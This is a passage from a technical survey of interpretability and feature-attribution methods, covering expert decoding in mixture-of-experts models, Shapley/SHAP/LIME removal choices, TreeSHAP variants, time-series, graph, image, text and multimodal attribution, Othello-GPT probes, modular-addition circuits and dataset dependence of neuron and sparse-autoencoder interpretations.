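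Ternovtsii and Bilak decoded each expert's output direction into words, as the logit lens does, and inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts. For about 15% of experts, the words fell into a single clear category, such as European capitals or number words. Another 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, 12% collected common tokens and fragments, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. These figures contradict their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction". An expert with one output direction can still promote several unrelated groups of words.

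The clear labels predicted the effects of some interventions. Steering the router towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "after", raised the probability of such words on 98% of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking one such expert lowered their probability by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking an expert for place names lowered theirs by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also changed nothing, but this is a weak control because the router would rarely have chosen that expert anyway. Blocking a different expert that the router chose would be a fairer comparison.

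In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) restricted each expert to adding to one coordinate of the residual vector, though it still reads the whole vector. No two experts in a layer share a coordinate, and the router selects 38 of 768 experts per token. This design (MoWE) gives the MLP updates to the residual stream preferred axes, which they normally lack, although attention and later layers can still mix the coordinates.

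The team trained models of this kind on ten billion tokens, along with standard dense and MoE models. To measure how readable a coordinate was, they had a language model describe it from passages where it was strongly active, then test the description on new passages. The score is lower when the description fits other coordinates equally well.

| Model | Loss | Specificity of coordinates | Specificity of SAE features |
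|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 | – |

The MoWE coordinates scored slightly higher than the features of an SAE trained on the dense model. The standard MoE scored lowest, but its score is for the coordinates it writes to, not the neurons inside its experts. The standard MoE also predicted text best, so MoWE's more readable coordinates came with substantially worse prediction in this experiment. MoWE's higher loss corresponds to a perplexity about 22% above that of the standard MoE, which used 3.3% more computation per token.

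Mankash and colleagues also edited the coordinates directly. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Adding the values of seven coordinates from this prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the prediction from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, they used 15 coordinates to detect hazardous requests. When they detected one, they added a stored pattern from one refusal. The next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model produced refusals for only two hazardous requests and no harmless ones.

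## Removing an input from tables, time series, graphs, images and text

Many attribution methods score an input variable by comparing the model's output with and without it. Most models can't accept an input with a missing entry, so the analyst has to replace the entry with something else. The choice of replacement can change which variables rank highest, even when the model and the scoring formula stay the same.

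### Three substitutes for a missing value

Suppose a model predicts health risk from height and weight, and an analyst wants to hide the weight of a person who is 190 cm tall.

- With a fixed baseline, the analyst replaces the weight with one chosen value, such as zero or the average weight.
- With marginal removal, the analyst draws weights from the whole population, ignoring the person's height, and averages the predictions.
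- With conditional removal, the analyst draws weights only from people who are about 190 cm tall and averages the predictions.

If x is the case, S the set of variables the analyst keeps, R the remaining variables, x′ a baseline and X a random draw from the data, the three versions of the output are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_R), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R)\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

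Some papers call marginal removal interventional and conditional removal observational. The two agree when the variables are independent.

A fixed baseline needs only one model run per set S, but a variable that already has its baseline value gets no credit. Integrated gradients also starts from a baseline, so it has the same weakness. GradientSHAP reduces it by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains.

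### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Removing one variable at a time can miss information that two variables share. If f(x₁, x₂) is the larger of the two inputs and both are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, solves this by adding the variables in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when its turn comes. With n variables in the set N, the score of variable i is

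$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the example, each input now scores ½. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the model's output for the case and its output with everything hidden. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods that apply this formula to model predictions. The formula does not specify v, so the analyst still has to choose what to substitute for hidden inputs.

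The choice of how to remove an input matters when variables are correlated. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂, but x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both have a mean of 0 and an observed value of 1.

| Variables kept | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when the analyst keeps x₂ and hides x₁. Marginal removal draws x₁ from the whole population, which averages 0. Conditional removal draws it from cases where x₂ is 1, and in those cases x₁ is also 1. With two variables, the Shapley formula averages two orders, so the marginal scores are

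$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$$

The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables, so general-purpose tools only sample them.

LIME also hides random combinations of inputs, but it summarises the results with a regression. For a text or image it works as follows:

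1. Divide the input into pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch random subsets of the pieces off and record the model's output each time.
3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which pieces are on, and read its coefficients as the scores.

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" alone −1, and "not" alone or an empty text 0. The best linear fit to these four scores, weighted equally, has a coefficient of 1 for "not", a coefficient of 0 for "bad" and an intercept of −0.5. It predicts 0.5 for the full phrase instead of 1, because a linear formula can't represent "not" reversing "bad". The Shapley values computed from the same scores are also 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

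KernelSHAP, a widely used SHAP tool, fits the same kind of regression as LIME but chooses the weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. On tables, the standard LIME software draws new values for each column separately, so it ignores correlations even among the columns it changes.

### The argument over marginal and conditional removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that marginal removal is correct. They reason that an explanation of a model concerns a computer program, whose inputs cause its output however height and weight are related in the world. To measure the effect of one input, the analyst should therefore set that input and leave the others distributed as usual, which gives the marginal expectation. Conditional removal gives credit to variables the program never uses, as it did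 to x₂ above.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, because conditional expectations are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should be defined with marginal expectations instead, and they warn against efforts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional ones more accurately.

The main objection is that marginal removal runs the model on impossible cases. In the example above, it combines x₁ = 1 with values such as x₂ = −2, although the two are always equal in the data. This can produce strange scores. The formula 11x₁ − 10x₂ gives the same output as x₁ on every real case. For a linear model with coefficients β and means μ, the marginal score of a variable is

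$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

so the marginal scores are now 11 and −10, while the conditional scores are still ½ and ½. The marginal scores describe the formula correctly, but the large opposing effects would appear only on inputs that never occur.

Marginal removal measures what happens to the output if someone changes one entry and nothing else, while conditional removal measures how much knowing the entry helps to predict the output. In the copied-variable example, both results are correct because changing x₂ does not affect the output, but knowing x₂ is enough to predict it exactly.

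Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make this case and test it on two applications. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

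The loan result follows almost directly from the formula for linear models. The marginal score β_i(x_i − μ_i) is the amount by which the log odds fall when the variable moves to its average, so changing the variables in any other order could not lower the log odds faster. The result confirms that marginal scores predict the effect of editing an entry, but not that a real applicant could change one entry without affecting the others.

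The second application concerns the data instead of the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by summing the measured activity of 40 genes in leukaemia patients, chosen at random from 1,000 genes, and adding noise. They trained a Lasso to predict it, which is a linear model that tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes, because these scores also give credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had ignored.

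However, marginal scores worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated variables, instead of the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop. For discovery, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the explanation.

Conditional scores can also reveal indirect dependence on a variable that the model doesn't receive. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it received a conditional score because it correlates with the inputs. The same approach could show that a lending model depends indirectly on a protected characteristic that its developers excluded. However, the scores also depend on which variables the analyst includes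 in the explanation. Adding body mass index lowered the importance of the other variables, even though the model hadn't changed.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes Chen and colleagues' claim that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications. It argues that this standard separates the model from the setting where people use it, and so reveals little about the model's effects on real populations. The loan model is an example, because a lender's decisions depend on the combinations of income, age and debt that real applicants have.

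Neither kind of score shows whether changing a variable would change the real outcome. *Null importance* (2026) treats this as a separate, causal question about how the outcome's distribution responds to an intervention. For example, a marginal score may correctly show that a model predicts lower mortality when waist circumference falls, but losing weight may not lower a patient's actual risk by as much.

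### Correlated columns and TreeSHAP

Many tables contain columns that measure nearly the same thing, such as income and credit limit. One solution is to remove correlated columns together. In the copied-variable example, x₁ and x₂ as a group score 1 under both marginal and conditional removal, so the two methods no longer disagree. However, the group's score doesn't show the analyst which column the model uses.

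TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree ensembles to avoid sampling subsets. A tree's output can be written as a sum over its leaves, where every leaf except the one the case reaches contributes zero. Shapley values of a sum can be computed one term at a time, so TreeSHAP computes them for each leaf and adds the results over leaves and trees.

For the marginal version, take a case x, one row z from a reference sample and one leaf with value c. Suppose that, among the variables tested on the path to the leaf, a of them pass only with their values from x, and b pass only with their values from z. A mixture of x and z reaches the leaf only if it takes all a values from x and all b values from z. If some variable passes with neither, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise the Shapley values are

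$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c \quad\text{for each of the } a, \qquad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c \quad\text{for each of the } b$$

For example, a leaf worth 6 that needs two values from x and none from z gives each of those two variables 3. TreeSHAP repeats this for every leaf and reference row, then averages over the rows. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), this all-or-nothing condition is why the method's running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. The result is exact for the chosen reference rows but is still an estimate for the whole population.

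The path-dependent version needs no reference sample. It follows the case's own branch when the tree tests a variable the analyst keeps, and follows both branches when the tree tests a hidden variable, weighting each by the share of training rows that took it. These shares depend on the earlier tests in the tree, so the scores can depend on how the tests are arranged.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, demonstrate this with two trees that compute the same function. Both predict 2.03 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, they predict 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 if x₁ is positive. One tree tests x₂ first and the other tests x₁ first. Of the training rows, 33% have both variables negative, 39% have both positive, 27% have only x₁ negative and 1% have only x₂ negative. For a case with x₁ negative and x₂ positive, the prediction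 is 1 and the average prediction is 1.74, so the scores must add up to −0.74. Applying the definitions gives the following scores, with conditional removal based on the variables' signs:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

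The path-dependent method ranks the variables differently for the two trees, although both trees give the same output for every input. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two first tests score almost equally on the standard criteria for building trees. A small change in the training data could therefore change which tree the algorithm builds, and so which variable appears more important.

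Papers disagree about whether path-dependent TreeSHAP is a conditional method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as an empirical conditional expectation, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also classes TreeSHAP as conditional. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent version generally matches neither the marginal nor the conditional definition, even with unlimited data. It equals the marginal version computed on the training data only when the variables are independent in that data.

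Users may not know which version they are using. Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP package uses the marginal version by default. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) says that the tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast.

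Liu and colleagues tested how much the approximation matters on 96 public datasets. They compared their own algorithm, FastPD, which estimates marginal quantities, with an older path-dependent algorithm that makes the same approximation as TreeSHAP. On 33 datasets, the importance of at least one leading variable or interaction differed by more than 30% between the two algorithms. On census data about income, FastPD's estimates showed that being a husband of working age slightly raised the prediction, while the path-dependent estimates showed no such effect.

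Even an exact marginal Shapley value can hide part of what a model does, because it adds a variable's own effect to a share of its interactions. Let f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, with independent variables that each have a mean of 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is −1. The variable x₁ contributes 1 on its own, and the interaction contributes −2. SHAP divides the interaction equally, so x₁ scores 1 − 1 = 0 and x₂ scores −1. An analyst might conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, although setting it to 0 would change the output from −1 to 0. FastPD reports main effects and interactions separately, and *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) proposes another way to separate them when variables are correlated.

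### Time series

A time series with several variables, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure recorded every hour, is a grid of variables and times. Replacing one reading with zero can introduce a dramatic event, since a heart rate of zero means the heart has stopped. Replacing it with the average or the previous reading is more realistic but may barely change the input, because neighbouring readings are usually similar. A low importance score for each reading then doesn't mean the whole period is unimportant.

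In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested whether heat maps can identify both the important times and the important variables. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models on artificial series in which only a known block of readings distinguished the two classes. They then scored each reading with gradient and masking methods and checked how well the highest-scoring readings matched the block.

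In general, no combination of model and method reliably identified the important readings. Ismail and colleagues attribute this mainly to the methods' failure to separate the grid's two dimensions, time and variable. For example, a method might find the right hour but also highlight variables that carried no signal at that hour.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions:

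1. Hide all variables at one time step and measure how much the heat map changes.
2. Repeat for every time step, and keep those with a large change.
3. Within those steps, hide one variable at a time and measure the change again.
4. Multiply the time score by the variable score.

This improved the heat maps substantially, but it requires many more heat maps per case and still depends on what replaces the hidden readings.

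Later benchmarks have focused on the tests themselves. A deletion test feeds the model unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) address this by training their models partly on series with randomly altered segments, so that a drop in the output during the test is less likely to be a reaction to the alteration itself. This makes the test fairer, but it evaluates explanations of a specially trained model, which may use different evidence from one trained in the usual way.

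*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes another problem. Many tests delete all the highest-ranked readings at once and measure the net change in the output. If one reading raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, deleting both may leave the output unchanged, so a method that correctly ranked them first gets a poor score. When Jang and colleagues deleted readings in stages and added up the absolute changes, ordinary integrated gradients outperformed several newer methods that had seemed better.

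### Graphs

In a graph network, deleting an edge changes the computation as well as the input. A node that averages the values of three neighbours, 6, 3 and 0, gets 3. If the analyst deletes the edge to the first neighbour, the node averages the other two values and gets 1.5. If the analyst keeps the edge and sets that neighbour's value to 0, the average is 1. Deleting only the edge to the second neighbour leaves the average at 3, even though that neighbour contributed to it, because the weight on each remaining neighbour rises from a third to a half.

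If the node adds its neighbours' values instead of averaging them, deleting an edge and setting the neighbour's value to 0 have the same effect in that layer. In networks with several layers, deleting the edge also blocks messages that more distant nodes would have sent through it. Some deletions create unrealistic graphs, such as a molecule with a missing bond. SubgraphX, which searches for important connected parts of a graph and scores them with Shapley values, therefore sets the variables of the nodes it hides to zero and keeps the edges. These nodes can still pass messages between their neighbours, so they are not completely removed.

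Researchers often test graph explanations by planting a pattern in the graph. One benchmark in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) attaches five-node "houses" to a random graph, and the network has to predict each node's position in a house. GNNExplainer learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, so that a small set of edges preserves the prediction. An edge in that set is correct if it belongs to the house.

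Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) criticise tests that score explanations against a planted pattern in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The planted pattern determined the labels, but the network may have learned a different rule. For example, it may recognise a house from only some of its edges, and a faithful explanation would then lose points for omitting the others.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this problem in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Their generator, ShapeGGen, creates graphs of varying size and structure with known explanations. They designed it to avoid redundant patterns that would give a network several ways to reach the right answer. This makes an accurate network more likely to use the intended pattern, but doesn't guarantee it. No explanation method did well on every measure, which included accuracy, faithfulness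 and stability. SubgraphX gave the most accurate explanations of node classifications on average.

### Images and text

For images, the usual substitutes are black, grey, the average colour, a blurred copy or content generated from the surroundings. A black fill can't reveal the importance of an object that is already black. Jia and colleagues found that replacing zero fill with blur on wafer maps changed which models' heat maps scored best. Generated content is closest to conditional removal and produces realistic images, but the generator may restore the object the analyst wanted to hide. If it replaces a dog's removed ear with another dog's ear, the prediction won't change, even if the classifier relied on the ear.

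One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model after removing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) removed the highest-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trained a new classifier and measured its accuracy. For several popular methods, accuracy fell no more than when pixels were ranked at random. But the new classifier can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. If two pixels always have the same value and the original classifier used only one, removing that one doesn't lower the new classifier's accuracy. The test therefore measures how much information about the class was lost from the data, not what the original classifier used.

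Text has no neutral value like grey in an image. Deleting a word shifts later words to earlier positions and often breaks the grammar. Replacing it with a mask symbol suits models trained with that symbol, but models that generate text from left to right may not have one. A language model can supply likely replacements, but these may include the original word. If the analyst hides "York" in "New York", the most likely replacement is "York", which leaves the text unchanged and makes the word seem unimportant.

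In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed how unreliable token deletion can be. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They reduced one question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the word "did", yet the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could not answer such shortened questions reliably. The model may behave unpredictably on text unlike its training data, so high confidence on a fragment doesn't show that the remaining word was the reason for the original answer.

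### Mixed inputs and LEMON

Some models combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as an X-ray and a clinical note. For these models, an analyst wants to know how much each modality contributed as well as which words or regions mattered. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies published between January 2020 and early 2024 that explained attention-based multimodal models. Attention was the most common basis for explanations, and the evaluations were mostly unsystematic.

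Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, extend LIME to mixed inputs. Their method divides each modality into pieces, hides random combinations across all modalities, and fits one linear formula to the outputs. If z_i records which pieces are visible in version i, y_i is the model's output and π_i is a weight that favours versions close to the original, LEMON minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\big(y_i-\beta_0-z_i^{\top}\beta\big)^2 + \lambda(1-\rho)\sum_m \tau_m\lVert\beta_m\rVert_2 + \lambda\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

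where β_m contains the coefficients for modality m. The first term fits the model's outputs. The second can set all the coefficients of a modality to zero together, and the third removes individual pieces. The factor τ_m corrects for modalities with many pieces or pieces that rarely change, while λ and ρ control how strong each penalty is.

LEMON only needs to query the model, but its formula is linear, so it cannot represent interactions between modalities. If a model answers "yes" only when the image shows a red bird and the text contains the word "red", LEMON will divide the importance between the two, just as it would for a model that adds up two independent pieces of evidence.

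Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with two other query-only methods, DIME and MM-SHAP, on questions about photographs. DIME separates each modality's contribution from the interaction between modalities before applying LIME, and MM-SHAP estimates Shapley values for words and image regions. The models were CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match, and LXMERT, a transformer that processes the question and image together. In this table, a higher deletion score is better, and stability is the rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same case.

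| Model and method | Deletion score | Stability | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP, MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP, LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT, DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT, MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT, LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

DIME had the best deletion score on both models, with LEMON second. LEMON's main advantage is that it needs less computation. Qin and colleagues claim that it makes 35 to 67 times fewer model calls, which is true on CLIP, but on LXMERT it makes only about 20 times fewer calls than MM-SHAP. They also claim that it runs two to eight times faster, but this is true only in comparison with DIME, and it is 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP. On CLIP, LEMON was the least stable of the three methods, and the deletion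 scores varied so much between questions that the differences in their averages are hard to interpret.

The paper also doesn't specify the values that replace hidden pieces, although the deletion scores depend on these values. It lists a benchmark on artificial data with known explanations among its contributions but reports no results from it, so the only evidence for faithfulness comes from deletion.

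A medical test of LEMON used CaMCheX, a model that predicts findings from a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs. The test compared LEMON's maps with regions marked by radiologists, in 24 cases where the model was confident and the radiologists were fairly certain. This comparison measures the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness. The eight highest-scoring image regions covered a median of 97% of the marked area, but a weighted measure of overlap had a median of only 41% because much of the score fell outside that area.

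On average, LEMON attributed 68% of its total coefficient size to the image, 26% to the text and 6% to the vital signs. But in one case, where the model predicted oedema (a build-up of fluid) with a probability of 0.977, nearly all the weight fell on the word "edema" in the clinical text. A developer could delete the word and run the model again. If the probability drops sharply, the model is repeating a diagnosis from the note instead of finding it in the X-ray.

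## How training data and the reference sample shape what a tool finds

Marginal and conditional removal take their replacement values from a reference sample, so a different sample can give different scores for the same model. Probes, SAEs and steering vectors depend on a sample too, because an analyst has to fit them to activations from some set of inputs. Even reading a neuron's meaning from the sentences that activate it most requires choosing which sentences to search. (In a diffusion model, the analyst also chooses between masked and unmasked positions.)

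The model's training data shapes what the model represents and in what form, while the reference sample affects how much of that a tool can find. A better sample can help if the original contained no examples of a concept, but not if the analyst is looking for the concept in a form the model doesn't use.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves such as "C5, D6". The model never saw the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that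 began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02% on unseen move sequences.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

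In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
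| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A small example shows why the first probe fails. Suppose the model stores +1 for a tile with the current player's disc and −1 for a tile with the opponent's:

| Player to move | Disc on the tile | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

Discs of either colour can have either value, so no threshold on the stored value separates black from white. Giving a linear probe the turn as a second number isn't enough, because the four cases then form the corners of a square with the black discs at opposite corners, and no straight line classifies more than three of them correctly. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying the two numbers. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something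 equivalent.

He also found that a linear probe is nearly perfect if it is fitted only on moves where the same colour plays, and that it works reasonably well on the other player's moves if its output is flipped. A linear probe could therefore read the board. The problem was that "black" corresponded to opposite values on alternate moves.

The training data explains why the model uses this form. Each game contains both players' moves, and the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A model that represents "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same computations for both players. If the model had learned to predict only Black's moves, "mine" would always have meant "black", and the original labels would probably have worked.

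Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added these directions to the residual stream and confirmed that the model uses them. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed the owner of one disc this way and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' nonlinear method. This check is necessary even when a probe has the right labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version of the model also encodes the board linearly but does not use that information to predict the next move.

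Training data also affects the result. When Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on about 112,000 championship games, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of tiles wrong. There were far fewer of these games than random ones, and they followed human strategies, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Modular addition

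A small, regular training task can make a nearly complete explanation of a model possible. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

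The network adds the numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum, 420°, is the same position as 60°, which is 2. The network does this at several speeds of rotation at once:

1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), for a few frequencies w_k = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs with the school formula for adding angles. If θ = w_k a and φ = w_k b, then cos(θ+φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, and a similar formula gives the sine.
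3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

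Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested this account and found that the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

This success depended on conditions that models trained on web text do not meet. The team could run the network on every possible input, so no unseen data could contradict the explanation. They also knew what algorithm to look for, because mathematicians already had a compact description of the task. Nobody can list every possible web page or write a formula for a good continuation, and a language model learns many tasks at once. Nanda, Chan and colleagues say that larger models use more and larger circuits,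 and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyze.

The analysis is already harder for other arithmetic tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not all modular operations have a known analytical algorithm. Even modular addition is still difficult to explain fully in large language models, according to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024).

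Training on the same task doesn't guarantee the same mechanism either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks switch sharply between the angle-adding algorithm and another as their width and the strength of attention change. But *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the known solutions. An explanation of one network is a good hypothesis about others trained on the same task, but the analyst still has to test it.

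### One BERT neuron on several datasets

For models trained on natural text, an analyst can search only a sample of possible inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of sample can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They recorded BERT's final-layer vector for each sentence and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value for a given neuron.

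Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning on each dataset. On the Quora questions, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To check whether this was typical, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Two annotators examined each set, and the table counts a pattern only if both found one.

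| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, which is less surprising because the "neurons" here are coordinates of the final-layer vector, not hidden units of an MLP.

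Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the vectors. Suppose each sentence is a point in two dimensions and the neuron's value is the first coordinate. In one dataset, the sentences with the highest values are questions about songs, near (5, 8). In another, they are sentences with dates, near (5, −8). The neuron has the same value for both groups, so it doesn't distinguish songs from dates. But the sentences in each group are close together and share a topic, so an analyst who sees only one dataset will find a convincing pattern. A linear classifier could tell the four real datasets apart with high accuracy, which supports this explanation. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there, and some found patterns much more often than others.

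Some directions did have a consistent relation to words. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far above chance. Most relations found in one dataset would therefore fail in at least one other.

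Later researchers have checked for this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top prompts for each neuron it studied came from at least two subsets of the Pile. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a neuron could pass with prompts from two similar subsets.

### Web text and chat data for sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns its dictionary from the reference sample, so a poorly chosen sample can leave a concept without an entry. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, which they treat as web text, and the other used the same number from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 entries and the same training settings, and both datasets had the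 same chat formatting.

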